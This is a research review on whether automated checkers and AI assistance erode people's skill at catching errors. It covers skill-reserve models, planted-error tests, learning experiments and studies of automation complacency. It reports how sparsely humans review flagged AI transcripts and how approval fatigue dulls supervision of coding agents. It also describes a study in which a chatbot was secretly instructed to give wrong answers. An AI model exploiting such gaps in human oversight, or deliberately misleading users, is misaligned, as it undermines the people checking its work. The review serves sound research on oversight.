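If an organisation waits until the checker fails to retrain its staff, their existing skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. Suppose the required standard is 1 unit of skill, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training starts to help after four periods. An organisation that starts with 1 unit at the first decision has 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 units at the next three, so it falls below the standard after the first decision. To have 1 unit left at the fourth decision, it must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372 units. If staff lose 15% per period, as in the main illustration, it must start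 with 1.63 units.

A high standard requires a lot of skill. To catch 90% of errors without its checker at a 5% false-alarm rate, an organisation needs a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93, which takes 8.31 units of skill. The organisation with the middle checker has 2.46 units. To allow for a four-period delay and a 15% loss per period, it would need about 13.5.

The buffer can be smaller if some trainees are due to qualify during the outage. Manual checking may also restore skill quickly enough to make up for the fading, since staff suddenly get much more practice. An organisation may need no human reserve if it has a second checker that still works or can safely postpone its decisions. A second checker is often realistic for code, but it adds much less than it seems to if both checkers rely on the same faulty reference material.

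The pattern of outages affects how much skill an organisation keeps, even if the checker is down 20% of the time in every case. If an outage today doesn't make one tomorrow more likely, the first unit of skill is worth the same whether or not the checker is working. If outages come in long spells, that unit is worth more than twice as much during an outage as it is while the checker works, so the organisation has more reason to train people once an outage has started than before it. A checker's average uptime is therefore a poor guide to how ready staff are to work without it.

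### When the result fails

A better checker sometimes makes skill more valuable. If reviewers may wrongly reject only 1% of sound work, they need very strong evidence before rejecting anything. When their evidence is weak, most faulty work falls well short of that threshold. A better checker adds evidence that brings faulty work closer to the threshold, where a little extra skill can be enough for reviewers to reject it. In the model, this happens only when the false-alarm limit is stricter than about 2.3% and the detection rate is below one half. Gan and Gan prove that if the working checker and the baseline evidence together catch at least half of errors, a better checker still reduces investment in skill, however strict the limit. So this exception doesn't weaken the result much.

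Exceptions outside the model may be more important. The formula assumes that a novice and an expert get the same amount of evidence from the checker, but some tools are far more useful to experts. For example, a program that traces where a wrong value came from may be little help to someone who doesn't understand the code. Improving such a tool could give organisations more reason to train people.

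Reviewers might also need little training to keep their skills. If a few hours a month of practice on prepared problems were enough, the loss of routine practice would matter very little. In the model, training takes the same effort whether or not there are known answers to practise on, so the model leaves out this part of the reverse hypothesis.

### What it implies for checkable work

The model has no variable for checkability, so it supports the direct hypothesis only if the best automatic checkers exist for the most checkable work, which is surely true, almost by definition. A proof checker or a good test suite is much stronger than any program that grades business strategies, so organisations have less reason to pay for human checking skill in mathematics and code.

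The illustration assumes the checker is down a fifth of the time, but a proof checker hardly ever is. With rarer outages, organisations would keep even less skill but would also need it less often, so skill could erode severely with little harm to supervision.

The harm is more likely to come from errors the checker could never catch. Each calculation in the model covers one class of errors. For bugs that no test covers, the test suite's d′ is zero, and improving the suite's performance on other bugs doesn't reduce the value of human skill at finding these. An organisation should therefore keep paying for that skill. But reviewers may have learned to notice such bugs while reading code for ordinary ones. Gan and Gan treat each skill as a separate task with its own rate of loss, so their model leaves out how practising one skill can build another.

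### Skill as a fallback

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does a job better than its worker does but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do the job alone. Keeping the worker involved while the AI is running lowers output, because the worker is slower or less accurate. The firm therefore does it only to maintain the worker's skill for when the AI fails.

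Singh and colleagues separate the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). If workers can't leave for another firm, greater future reliability reduces how much the firm involves them or leaves it unchanged. Greater future capability has no effect, because the model assumes that a worker's skill matters only when the AI is off. In Gan and Gan's model, people also add evidence while the checker is running, so a more accurate checker can replace them even if it is no more reliable. That assumption seems right for a reviewer who catches some bugs that a scanner misses. The assumption of Singh and colleagues fits better for a proof step that a computer has already verified, because the reviewer has nothing to add.

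Reliability also affects how much involvement a worker needs to avoid losing skill. The share of the work that must pass through the worker to hold skill steady is

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's chance of failing, γ is the rate at which skill erodes and φ is the rate of learning. In one of their examples, γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5. With an AI that fails 45% of the time, 57% of the work must pass through the worker. With one that fails 5% of the time, the figure is 92%. In this model, people learn best from an AI that mostly works but sometimes leaves them to cope alone. Singh and colleagues assumed that learning pattern rather than measuring it.

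Competition for workers can change the result. If pay is standardised, firms may attract staff by offering jobs that build skill, and a more capable AI can then lead a firm to involve its workers more. The firm also focuses less on the least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to turn into an adequate fallback, and more on the most skilled of those whom the AI still outperforms. But if workers respond only weakly to such offers, firms invest no more than they would without competition, and usually less, because rivals can hire the workers they train. Programmers who care strongly about keeping their skills might therefore keep more of them than Gan and Gan's model suggests.

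### Measuring the reserve with planted errors

Real errors are often too rare to test people on, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in some already verified work and mixing it with verified work that has none. Reviewers examine some cases with the checker and others without it, which gives a d′ for each condition.

The unaided d′², minus the baseline, measures the reserve. The difference between d′² with and without the checker measures how much the checker adds. Testers also run the checker alone on the same cases to find out how much it could add. Suppose the staff's d′² is 2.71 without the checker and 6 with it, while the checker's own is 6.25. The checker has added 3.29, about half of what it could. It may catch mostly the same errors as the staff, or the staff may defer to it even when they have good reason not to, which is a form of automation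 bias (following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system didn't flag it). The checker may also add less because it gives only a pass or a fail.

Testing the checker on its own is worthwhile because it can be surprisingly poor. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, and measured how many of them different AI reviewers caught. Two systems built to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine-learning papers. Repeating such a test on current work can also reveal that a once-good checker has stopped working, for example because the software now does things the checker doesn't cover.

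Airports have long tested security officers in a similar way. Their X-ray systems insert images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and record whether the officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport. Officers who did better on the inserted images were also better at catching people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. This is encouraging, especially since in an earlier study, officers at an international airport said that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. But the airport's system recorded only hits and misses on the inserted images, so d′ can't be calculated from these results.

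The method needs many cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 inserted images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. That is enough for a rough comparison. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the standard formula, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 images per officer.

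Measuring a decline is harder still. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures the middle organisation's d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. Without practice or training, its staff's d′² would fall by 0.37 in one period, so one test before and one after would almost certainly fail to show the loss. By the same approximation, each test would need roughly 3,600 cases of each kind for the loss to be twice its standard error. After five periods without practice, the loss would be about 1.4, and about 200 of each would be enough. Organisations can also combine results from many people.

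Some supervisors of AI review very few cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. At that rate, even a test with 200 cases would take up four weeks of human review.

### The proposed study

Gan and Gan propose testing whether better checkers erode skill by giving teams a checking tool in random order. Every team eventually gets the tool, but at any moment some have used it for longer than others. Researchers would measure each team's skill beforehand, record how much practice and training people get afterwards, and periodically test them without the tool. Comparing teams at the same date would separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed over time. Researchers could also randomly assign extra training to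 see whether it prevents any decline.

The main risk to the study is that teams may change how they work before the tool arrives, or learn from teams that already have it. Gan and Gan suggest randomising clusters of teams to limit learning between teams. It would also be hard to keep the test cases comparable for long enough, particularly in software, where the AI tools and the code both change quickly.

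The design compares having a tool with not having it yet, but the model's distinctive prediction is about better and worse tools. Giving some teams a weaker checker for the whole study would test that prediction more directly. The study would also have to include less checkable work to test the direct hypothesis.

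## Experiments on learning with and without AI

The simplest way to measure how AI affects a skill is to let a randomly chosen half of a group use AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Researchers have done this with programming, mathematics, reading and writing. In some experiments the people who had used AI did worse than the control group, and in others they did better.

Most researchers express the difference in standard deviations (SD) of the test scores. An effect of −0.5 SD means the AI group's average was half a standard deviation below the control group's. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 69% of the control group.

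### Programming

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full on request. Everyone could run their code and search the web. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

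The quiz is unusually relevant to supervision because it largely tested checking skill. Participants had to find errors, work out what a piece of code does and explain how the library works, but didn't have to write any code. The AI group's average was about 50%, which was 0.74 standard deviations below the control group's. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the control group's average as 67%, but the paper's difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz implies about 65%. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

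Shen and Tamkin attribute the result to the control group learning from its mistakes. The median control participant ran into three errors and the median AI user only one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation without waiting for it to finish, and the quiz covered the same ideas. Both groups could check their code automatically by running it, but the AI's code usually worked the first time, so its users learned less from the check. This is a problem for the reverse hypothesis, which assumes that quick feedback protects skill in checkable work.

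By watching screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
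| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, slightly above the control group. This doesn't establish that asking for explanations prevents the loss, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who already understood this kind of programming may have both asked better questions and scored higher. The people who handed over the checking scored lowest, but there were only four of them, too few to support a strong conclusion, and they may have been struggling from the start.

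The overall result is imprecise too. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. A pilot study with 20 people had found a loss of 1.7 SD, more than twice the main study's estimate. In two earlier pilots that used a different recruitment platform, 35% and then about 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task if AI does it, but points out that they may do more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task learns just as much overall by completing a third more tasks in the same time. The AI users in this experiment were nowhere near that much faster, though Goedecke notes that half of them spent time retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it. He also criticises the experiment for using GPT-4o,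 which was already an old model. A better model might have saved more time, but it would presumably also have left users with fewer errors to learn from.

### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high-school students. The students came from about 50 classes at a school in Turkey, and the experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of complete solutions.

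According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group during practice, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% worse than the control group. KQED reported in *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* that the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group on that exam.

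The guided tutor therefore prevented the loss. The researchers assigned the tools, so students' own habits can't explain the result, as they might in the Trio experiment. But students who did more than twice as well during practice with the tutor gained nothing in the exam, so scores achieved with AI are a very poor guide to what people have learned.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looks for effects of AI use after only 10 to 15 minutes. In the first experiment, 12 fraction problems were given to American adults, some of whom had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%,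 an effect of −0.45 SD.

That figure is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying answers. In total, exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with easy problems beforehand. Both groups then lost about 12%, and the effect shrank to −0.20 SD, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%.

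The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. After five questions with or without AI, the AI group answered 76% of the next three correctly and the control group 89%, an effect of −0.42 SD. These questions have an answer key, even though the meaning of a passage can be contentious, so the reading task, like the arithmetic one, was highly checkable. The confidence intervals of the last two experiments overlap a lot, so reading may not have suffered more than arithmetic.

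Some of the loss came from giving up rather than from forgetting fractions in a quarter of an hour. People could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on right answers. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the test problems and the control group skipped 11%. Even if AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, this would explain only about half of the gap in correct answers. The proportion is similar in the other two experiments. The rest may reflect less effort on the problems they did attempt, or less practice beforehand. The test came immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts even an hour.

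In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on the screening problems, which is some evidence that they started out alike, but there were only three of these problems and they were easy.

### Learning about a new subject

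*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports less gloomy results. The researchers gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchains, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without help.

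The group with access to AI scored 0.27 SD higher on the first test, although up to a third of that gain may have come from cheating, which was more common in this group. They were still 0.27 SD ahead a week later. Their unaided essays were better in style (by 0.30 SD) and relevance (by 0.26 SD). Overall essay quality was 0.20 SD higher, but that difference could be due to chance. An AI model and human graders with postgraduate degrees both marked the essays.

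This comes close to comparing checkable and less checkable work in the same people, because only the tests have an answer key. AI seems to have helped about equally with the tests and the essays. However, the students knew very little about their topics beforehand, so they had hardly any knowledge to lose, and the tests and essays both covered the topic they had studied with AI.

In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) got the opposite result in a similar setting. 120 undergraduates studied AI as a subject, either with ChatGPT or with traditional methods only, and the ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Perhaps gains that last a week disappear by six weeks, but the students may also have used AI differently. Contractor and Reyes's students worked in a laboratory with little else to do, and AI didn't change how long they spent learning. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge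 that students doing ordinary coursework often use AI to save time. They cite a study of such coursework by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which AI raised homework marks and lowered exam marks. Exam marks fell mostly among students who finished their homework suspiciously quickly and did well on it.

### Writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) attracted a lot of attention but provides little evidence about writing skill. Fifty-four students wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google Search or with neither, while researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, reports that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity across several brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered less of what they had written. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote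 without ChatGPT, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants were left by that session.

Kosmyna and colleagues didn't test how well people could write without AI. People who paste in a sentence will naturally have trouble quoting it, but this doesn't mean they have become worse at writing. In a comment on the experiment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also recommend interpreting the results more conservatively.

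Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, did test unaided writing, on a much larger sample. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more", then divided them into three groups. One practised by rewriting a job applicant's cover letter with an AI tool that instantly applied the principles, another rewrote the same letter alone, and the third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

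People who practised with AI wrote better letters than those who practised alone, by 0.38 SD on the same day and 0.41 SD a day later. The AI group pressed about a quarter as many keys during practice. In a later experiment, people who only saw a letter revised by the AI improved as much as people who practised with the AI, so the benefit seems to come from seeing a good example.

The graders scored the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, so the AI group may partly have learned what the graders wanted. Lira and colleagues partly addressed this by showing pairs of letters to other people, who chose the applicant they would rather interview. These judges picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from the group that practised alone 50% of the time, a small but real difference. In another experiment, people who practised with AI scored 0.20 SD higher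 on the five principles than people who received feedback from professional editors, but the two groups' letters were equally likely to win an interview.

### Office work, customer service and design

Shen and Tamkin describe two experiments on office work in which people gained nothing lasting from AI. Wu and colleagues had people write things like performance reviews and welcoming emails. AI improved the results, but the improvement disappeared when people did later tasks alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same when consultants without technical training used AI for data science. Data science work is generally easier to check than a performance review, so checkability made no obvious difference here. Skill didn't clearly erode in either experiment, since people can lose a temporary boost without ending up worse than before.

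Customer-service workers seem to have kept more of their gains. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied call-centre workers whose AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems on average. The workers kept some of this improvement during outages of the assistant. Contractor and Reyes cite the study as evidence that AI can help workers learn. Support workers may have learned because they see the AI's suggestions many times a day and often find out quickly whether the suggestions worked. But the study compares their performance during outages only with their performance before they got the assistant, so they might have improved as much by practising without it for the same length of time.

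There is less evidence about creative work. *PAUSE* describes an experiment in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or no aid. The experiment measured what they made with AI, so it can't show whether they became less creative without it. None of these experiments tests legal or strategic judgement after people have used AI, which is the evidence most needed to test the spillover hypothesis.

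### Do guided tools prevent the loss?

The exam that Bastani and colleagues gave is still the best evidence that how people use AI affects how much they learn. Other studies point the same way, but their evidence is weaker because participants chose how to use the AI. Contractor and Reyes sorted their AI users by reading their conversations. About a third mostly had the AI do the work. Their essays were 0.54 SD better than the control group's while they had AI, but only 0.02 SD better a week later without it. About half used the AI mainly to help them do the work themselves, and they still scored 0.29 SD above the control group on the later test. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who stayed mentally involved while using AI also did better alone afterwards, but says its design can't establish that the involvement was the cause.

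Guided help can improve learning as well as prevent harm. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help was not statistically significant.

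Like other practice material, guided tools may be easiest to provide for checkable work because, according to the same paper, an AI system can automatically produce good worked solutions only in subjects where it answers questions correctly. But people also have to want a tutor, and most of the AI users in the second fractions experiment just wanted the answers.

### The results side by side

The table lists measures roughly from most to least checkable. A negative effect means that people who had used AI did worse without it than the control group.

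| Experiment | Unaided test | People | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a programming library | 52 | Minutes | −0.74 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Fractions | 305 | None | −0.45 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | 585 | None | −0.20 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | School mathematics exam | Nearly 1,000 in all | After practice | −0.19 SD |
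| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Same exam | As above | After practice | About zero |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading comprehension | 168 | None | −0.42 SD |
| Barcaui | Knowledge of AI | 120 | 45 days | Negative |
| Contractor and Reyes | Knowledge of a technical topic | 211 | A week | +0.27 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essay on the same topic | As above | A week | +0.20 SD, not significant |
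| Lira and colleagues | Cover letter | 2,238 | A day | +0.41 SD |

The largest loss is in programming and the largest gain is in writing, which fits the direct hypothesis, but this pattern isn't robust. Contractor and Reyes mention another programming experiment, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), in which people who had learned with AI did 0.41 SD better at modifying code a week later, a gain as large as the one in letter-writing. Contractor and Reyes also compared 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments on learning with AI and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for people, and the gains often came from tools designed as coaches. How people use AI may therefore matter more than how checkable the task is.

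### Why the effects can't simply be ranked

Shen and Tamkin report a loss of 17%, as do Bastani and colleagues, but the two figures are in different units. Shen and Tamkin's is in percentage points on a quiz, and should be about 15. Bastani and colleagues' is a fraction of the control group's exam score. In standard deviations, the loss in Shen and Tamkin's study is almost four times the loss in the other.

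Standard deviations put the results on a common scale but create another problem, because noisy measurement makes effects look smaller. How much smaller depends on the test's reliability (the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise):

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

Suppose AI use lowers people's true skill by 0.5 SD in both coding and essay writing. A coding test with a reliability of 0.9 would show a loss of 0.47 SD. Essay marks with a reliability of 0.5, which might happen with one grader per essay, would show a loss of only 0.35 SD. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that coding skill had declined more. They can reduce the problem by averaging several graders' marks, as Contractor and Reyes did, or correct for it if they know the reliability. The correction doesn't help if the graders reliably measure the wrong thing, such as how closely a letter follows five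 principles.

Some effects in the table may be positive because the AI did different things in different experiments. Noise doesn't explain them, since it can't turn a loss into a gain. The assistant in the fractions experiments gave people answers they were supposed to work out, while the letter-writing tool showed people how to apply principles they had just learned. Swapping the tools might well have reversed the results.

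Most participants were also learning something new. Over half of the programmers in the Trio experiment had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used the library. The experiments therefore mostly measure the start of never-skilling and provide very little evidence about what happens to an expert who stops practising for years. Most tests came within a week, and several within minutes. A small loss after one session could build up over hundreds of sessions, or disappear once someone needs the skill and spends an afternoon relearning it.

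### Did any experiment vary checkability?

None of these experiments varied checkability itself, for example by giving only some people a way to check their answers. Liu and colleagues compared two subject areas, but both had answer keys. Contractor and Reyes measured a checkable result and a less checkable one, but the students produced both after the same session with AI.

*PAUSE* describes an observational study of 3.2 million interactions with an automated tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. This fits one step of the direct hypothesis, that people stop practising what they can delegate. But the study sorted problems by how easily AI could do them, which isn't the same as how easily someone can check the answers.

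The control groups also differed in the feedback they got. In the Trio experiment, people working alone saw an error message when their code failed, and in the fractions experiments they saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. People who practised cover letters alone got no such feedback, and a day later they wrote no better than people who hadn't practised at all. So AI may do more damage in checkable work because the practice it replaces there teaches people more than practising writing alone does. This is speculative, partly because the letter-writers practised for only about four minutes. Researchers could test it by giving half of the people who practise writing alone a score after each draft. If the explanation is right, practice with AI should have a smaller advantage over practice with scores than over practice without them.

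## Experiments on how well people catch AI's errors

Suppose a programmer approves AI-written code that skips the last customer on every list. The programmer may not have been paying attention, may have noticed something odd but assumed the AI was right, or may have lost the skill to recognise such a bug. The code fails the same way in each case, but only the loss of skill counts as erosion. More practice at finding bugs would do little for a programmer who wasn't paying attention.

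Researchers can separate these causes by showing people the same error under different conditions. If people find it easily once they are told to look for an error, they still have the skill. If they catch it when working alone but miss it when an AI has endorsed the faulty work, they are either deferring to the AI or looking less carefully because of it. Eye-tracking and reading times can help distinguish the two. If they miss it even when they work alone and look carefully, they lack the skill. To attribute that lack to AI, researchers also need an earlier test of the same people or a comparison group that hasn't used AI.

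Most experiments on catching errors take place in one sitting, which is too short for an established skill to fade, so they mainly measure attention and deference to the AI. Longer studies are scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical research, found that few papers mentioned deskilling and none tested it systematically by following clinicians over time.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

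Automation complacency means watching a usually reliable system less closely and so missing its failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. In the study, 40 participants used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

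For some people, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Since some of the constant routines were unreliable, how well people catch a routine's errors seems to depend on its consistency as well as its reliability.

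When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. This suggests the people who missed failures while flying had the skill to notice them but were attending to something else. The result is also more hopeful than Bainbridge's view of monitoring, although each session lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could keep watching.

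Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency in both experts and novices, mainly when people had to divide their attention among several tasks, and simple practice didn't remove it. Experts also showed automation bias, such as following a system's wrong advice, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

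Developers who supervise coding agents are often in the same position as the busy pilot. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that the user stops paying attention to what they are approving.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have studied it mostly in visual search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, even trained people miss rare targets, with radiologists missing as many as 30% and baggage screeners as many as 95%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026)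 adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare.

Part of the effect can occur without any loss of skill or attention. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a shift in how much evidence people require before they report a target. The reviewer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 2, catches 84% of errors and wrongly rejects 16% of sound work. If errors become rare and the reviewer starts to require stronger evidence, they might wrongly reject only 2% of sound work but catch just 50% of errors. Their miss rate would triple, even though they could still tell errors from sound work as well as before.

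A stricter threshold for flagging errors may be sensible. Among 1,000 pieces of work with 10 errors, a reviewer who uses it misses about three more errors but raises about 130 fewer false alarms. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a missed error does.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses at low prevalence to people's minds drifting from the task.

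When people review an AI's work, the prevalence of errors is the AI's error rate. The better the AI, the larger the share of its remaining errors people are likely to miss, so the effect should be strongest where AI is most reliable, which includes much checkable work. But the total number of missed errors can still fall. When targets in the baggage task became 50 times rarer, the miss rate rose fourfold, so people missed about 92% fewer targets overall. A more reliable AI may therefore be safer even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, unless the remaining errors are unusually harmful.

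The effect also means that a test in which half the work is faulty will make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are in everyday use of AI.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) tested how an AI's accuracy affects the people using it. People searched images for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around the letters it had supposedly found. When the boxes were more accurate, people were faster and made fewer mistakes overall, but they more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. Checking a box only required reading one letter, so easy checking didn't protect them from complacency. When the AI was inaccurate, people who recognised this searched thoroughly, while those who overestimated it missed many of the targets it hadn't boxed.

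### Making answers easier to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 participants, which come closest to testing checkability itself. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone (83.5%). Some participants also saw the AI's answer explained by a path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

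Without the path, people over-relied on the AI more in medium-sized mazes than in easy ones. Showing the path did not clearly change over-reliance in either, but reduced it in the hardest mazes, where following the path saved the most effort. A written version of the path ("left, up, right, up...") was much harder to follow, and people who had it did no better than people with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

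In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could easily be several percent. The colour change also showed people that the path was wrong, much as a failed software test shows that code is wrong, so the result is weak evidence about how well people check when they have to find the error themselves.

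Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five, the explanation allowed verification, as when an AI answers a factual question and shows the passage that contains the answer. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation usually showed what had influenced the AI, for example by highlighting the words it had weighted most heavily. In 21 of these, people and AI together did not beat the better of the two alone, and in the remaining three they did so even without the explanation.

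That result is suspiciously tidy, since Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the original results were public, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. But their argument is plausible. A person can see whether a path crosses a wall, but knowing which facts led an AI to predict that a defendant will reoffend doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Such explanations can do harm, because people tend to trust an AI more when it explains itself, whether or not it is right.

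Many of the tasks in which explanations failed were predictions, such as whether someone would reoffend or how share prices would move. These can be checked only later, so no explanation could have let people verify them on the spot. For a single decision, then, people should be better at supervising AI in checkable work than in other work.

### Cheap to check, but nobody checks

People can accept a wrong answer even when checking it would take seconds. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

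Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this kind. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8%.

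People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Their average confidence rating was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure is too high as a measure of the AI's influence, because people often reach the same wrong answers by themselves. People working alone got about 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot would have had about the same error rate alone, it caused only around a third of the wrong answers they accepted from it. Shaw and Nave also count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, even when the person thought about the puzzle and agreed with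 the answer.

In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. The effect on puzzle-solving was more complicated:

| Puzzles solved | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
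| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

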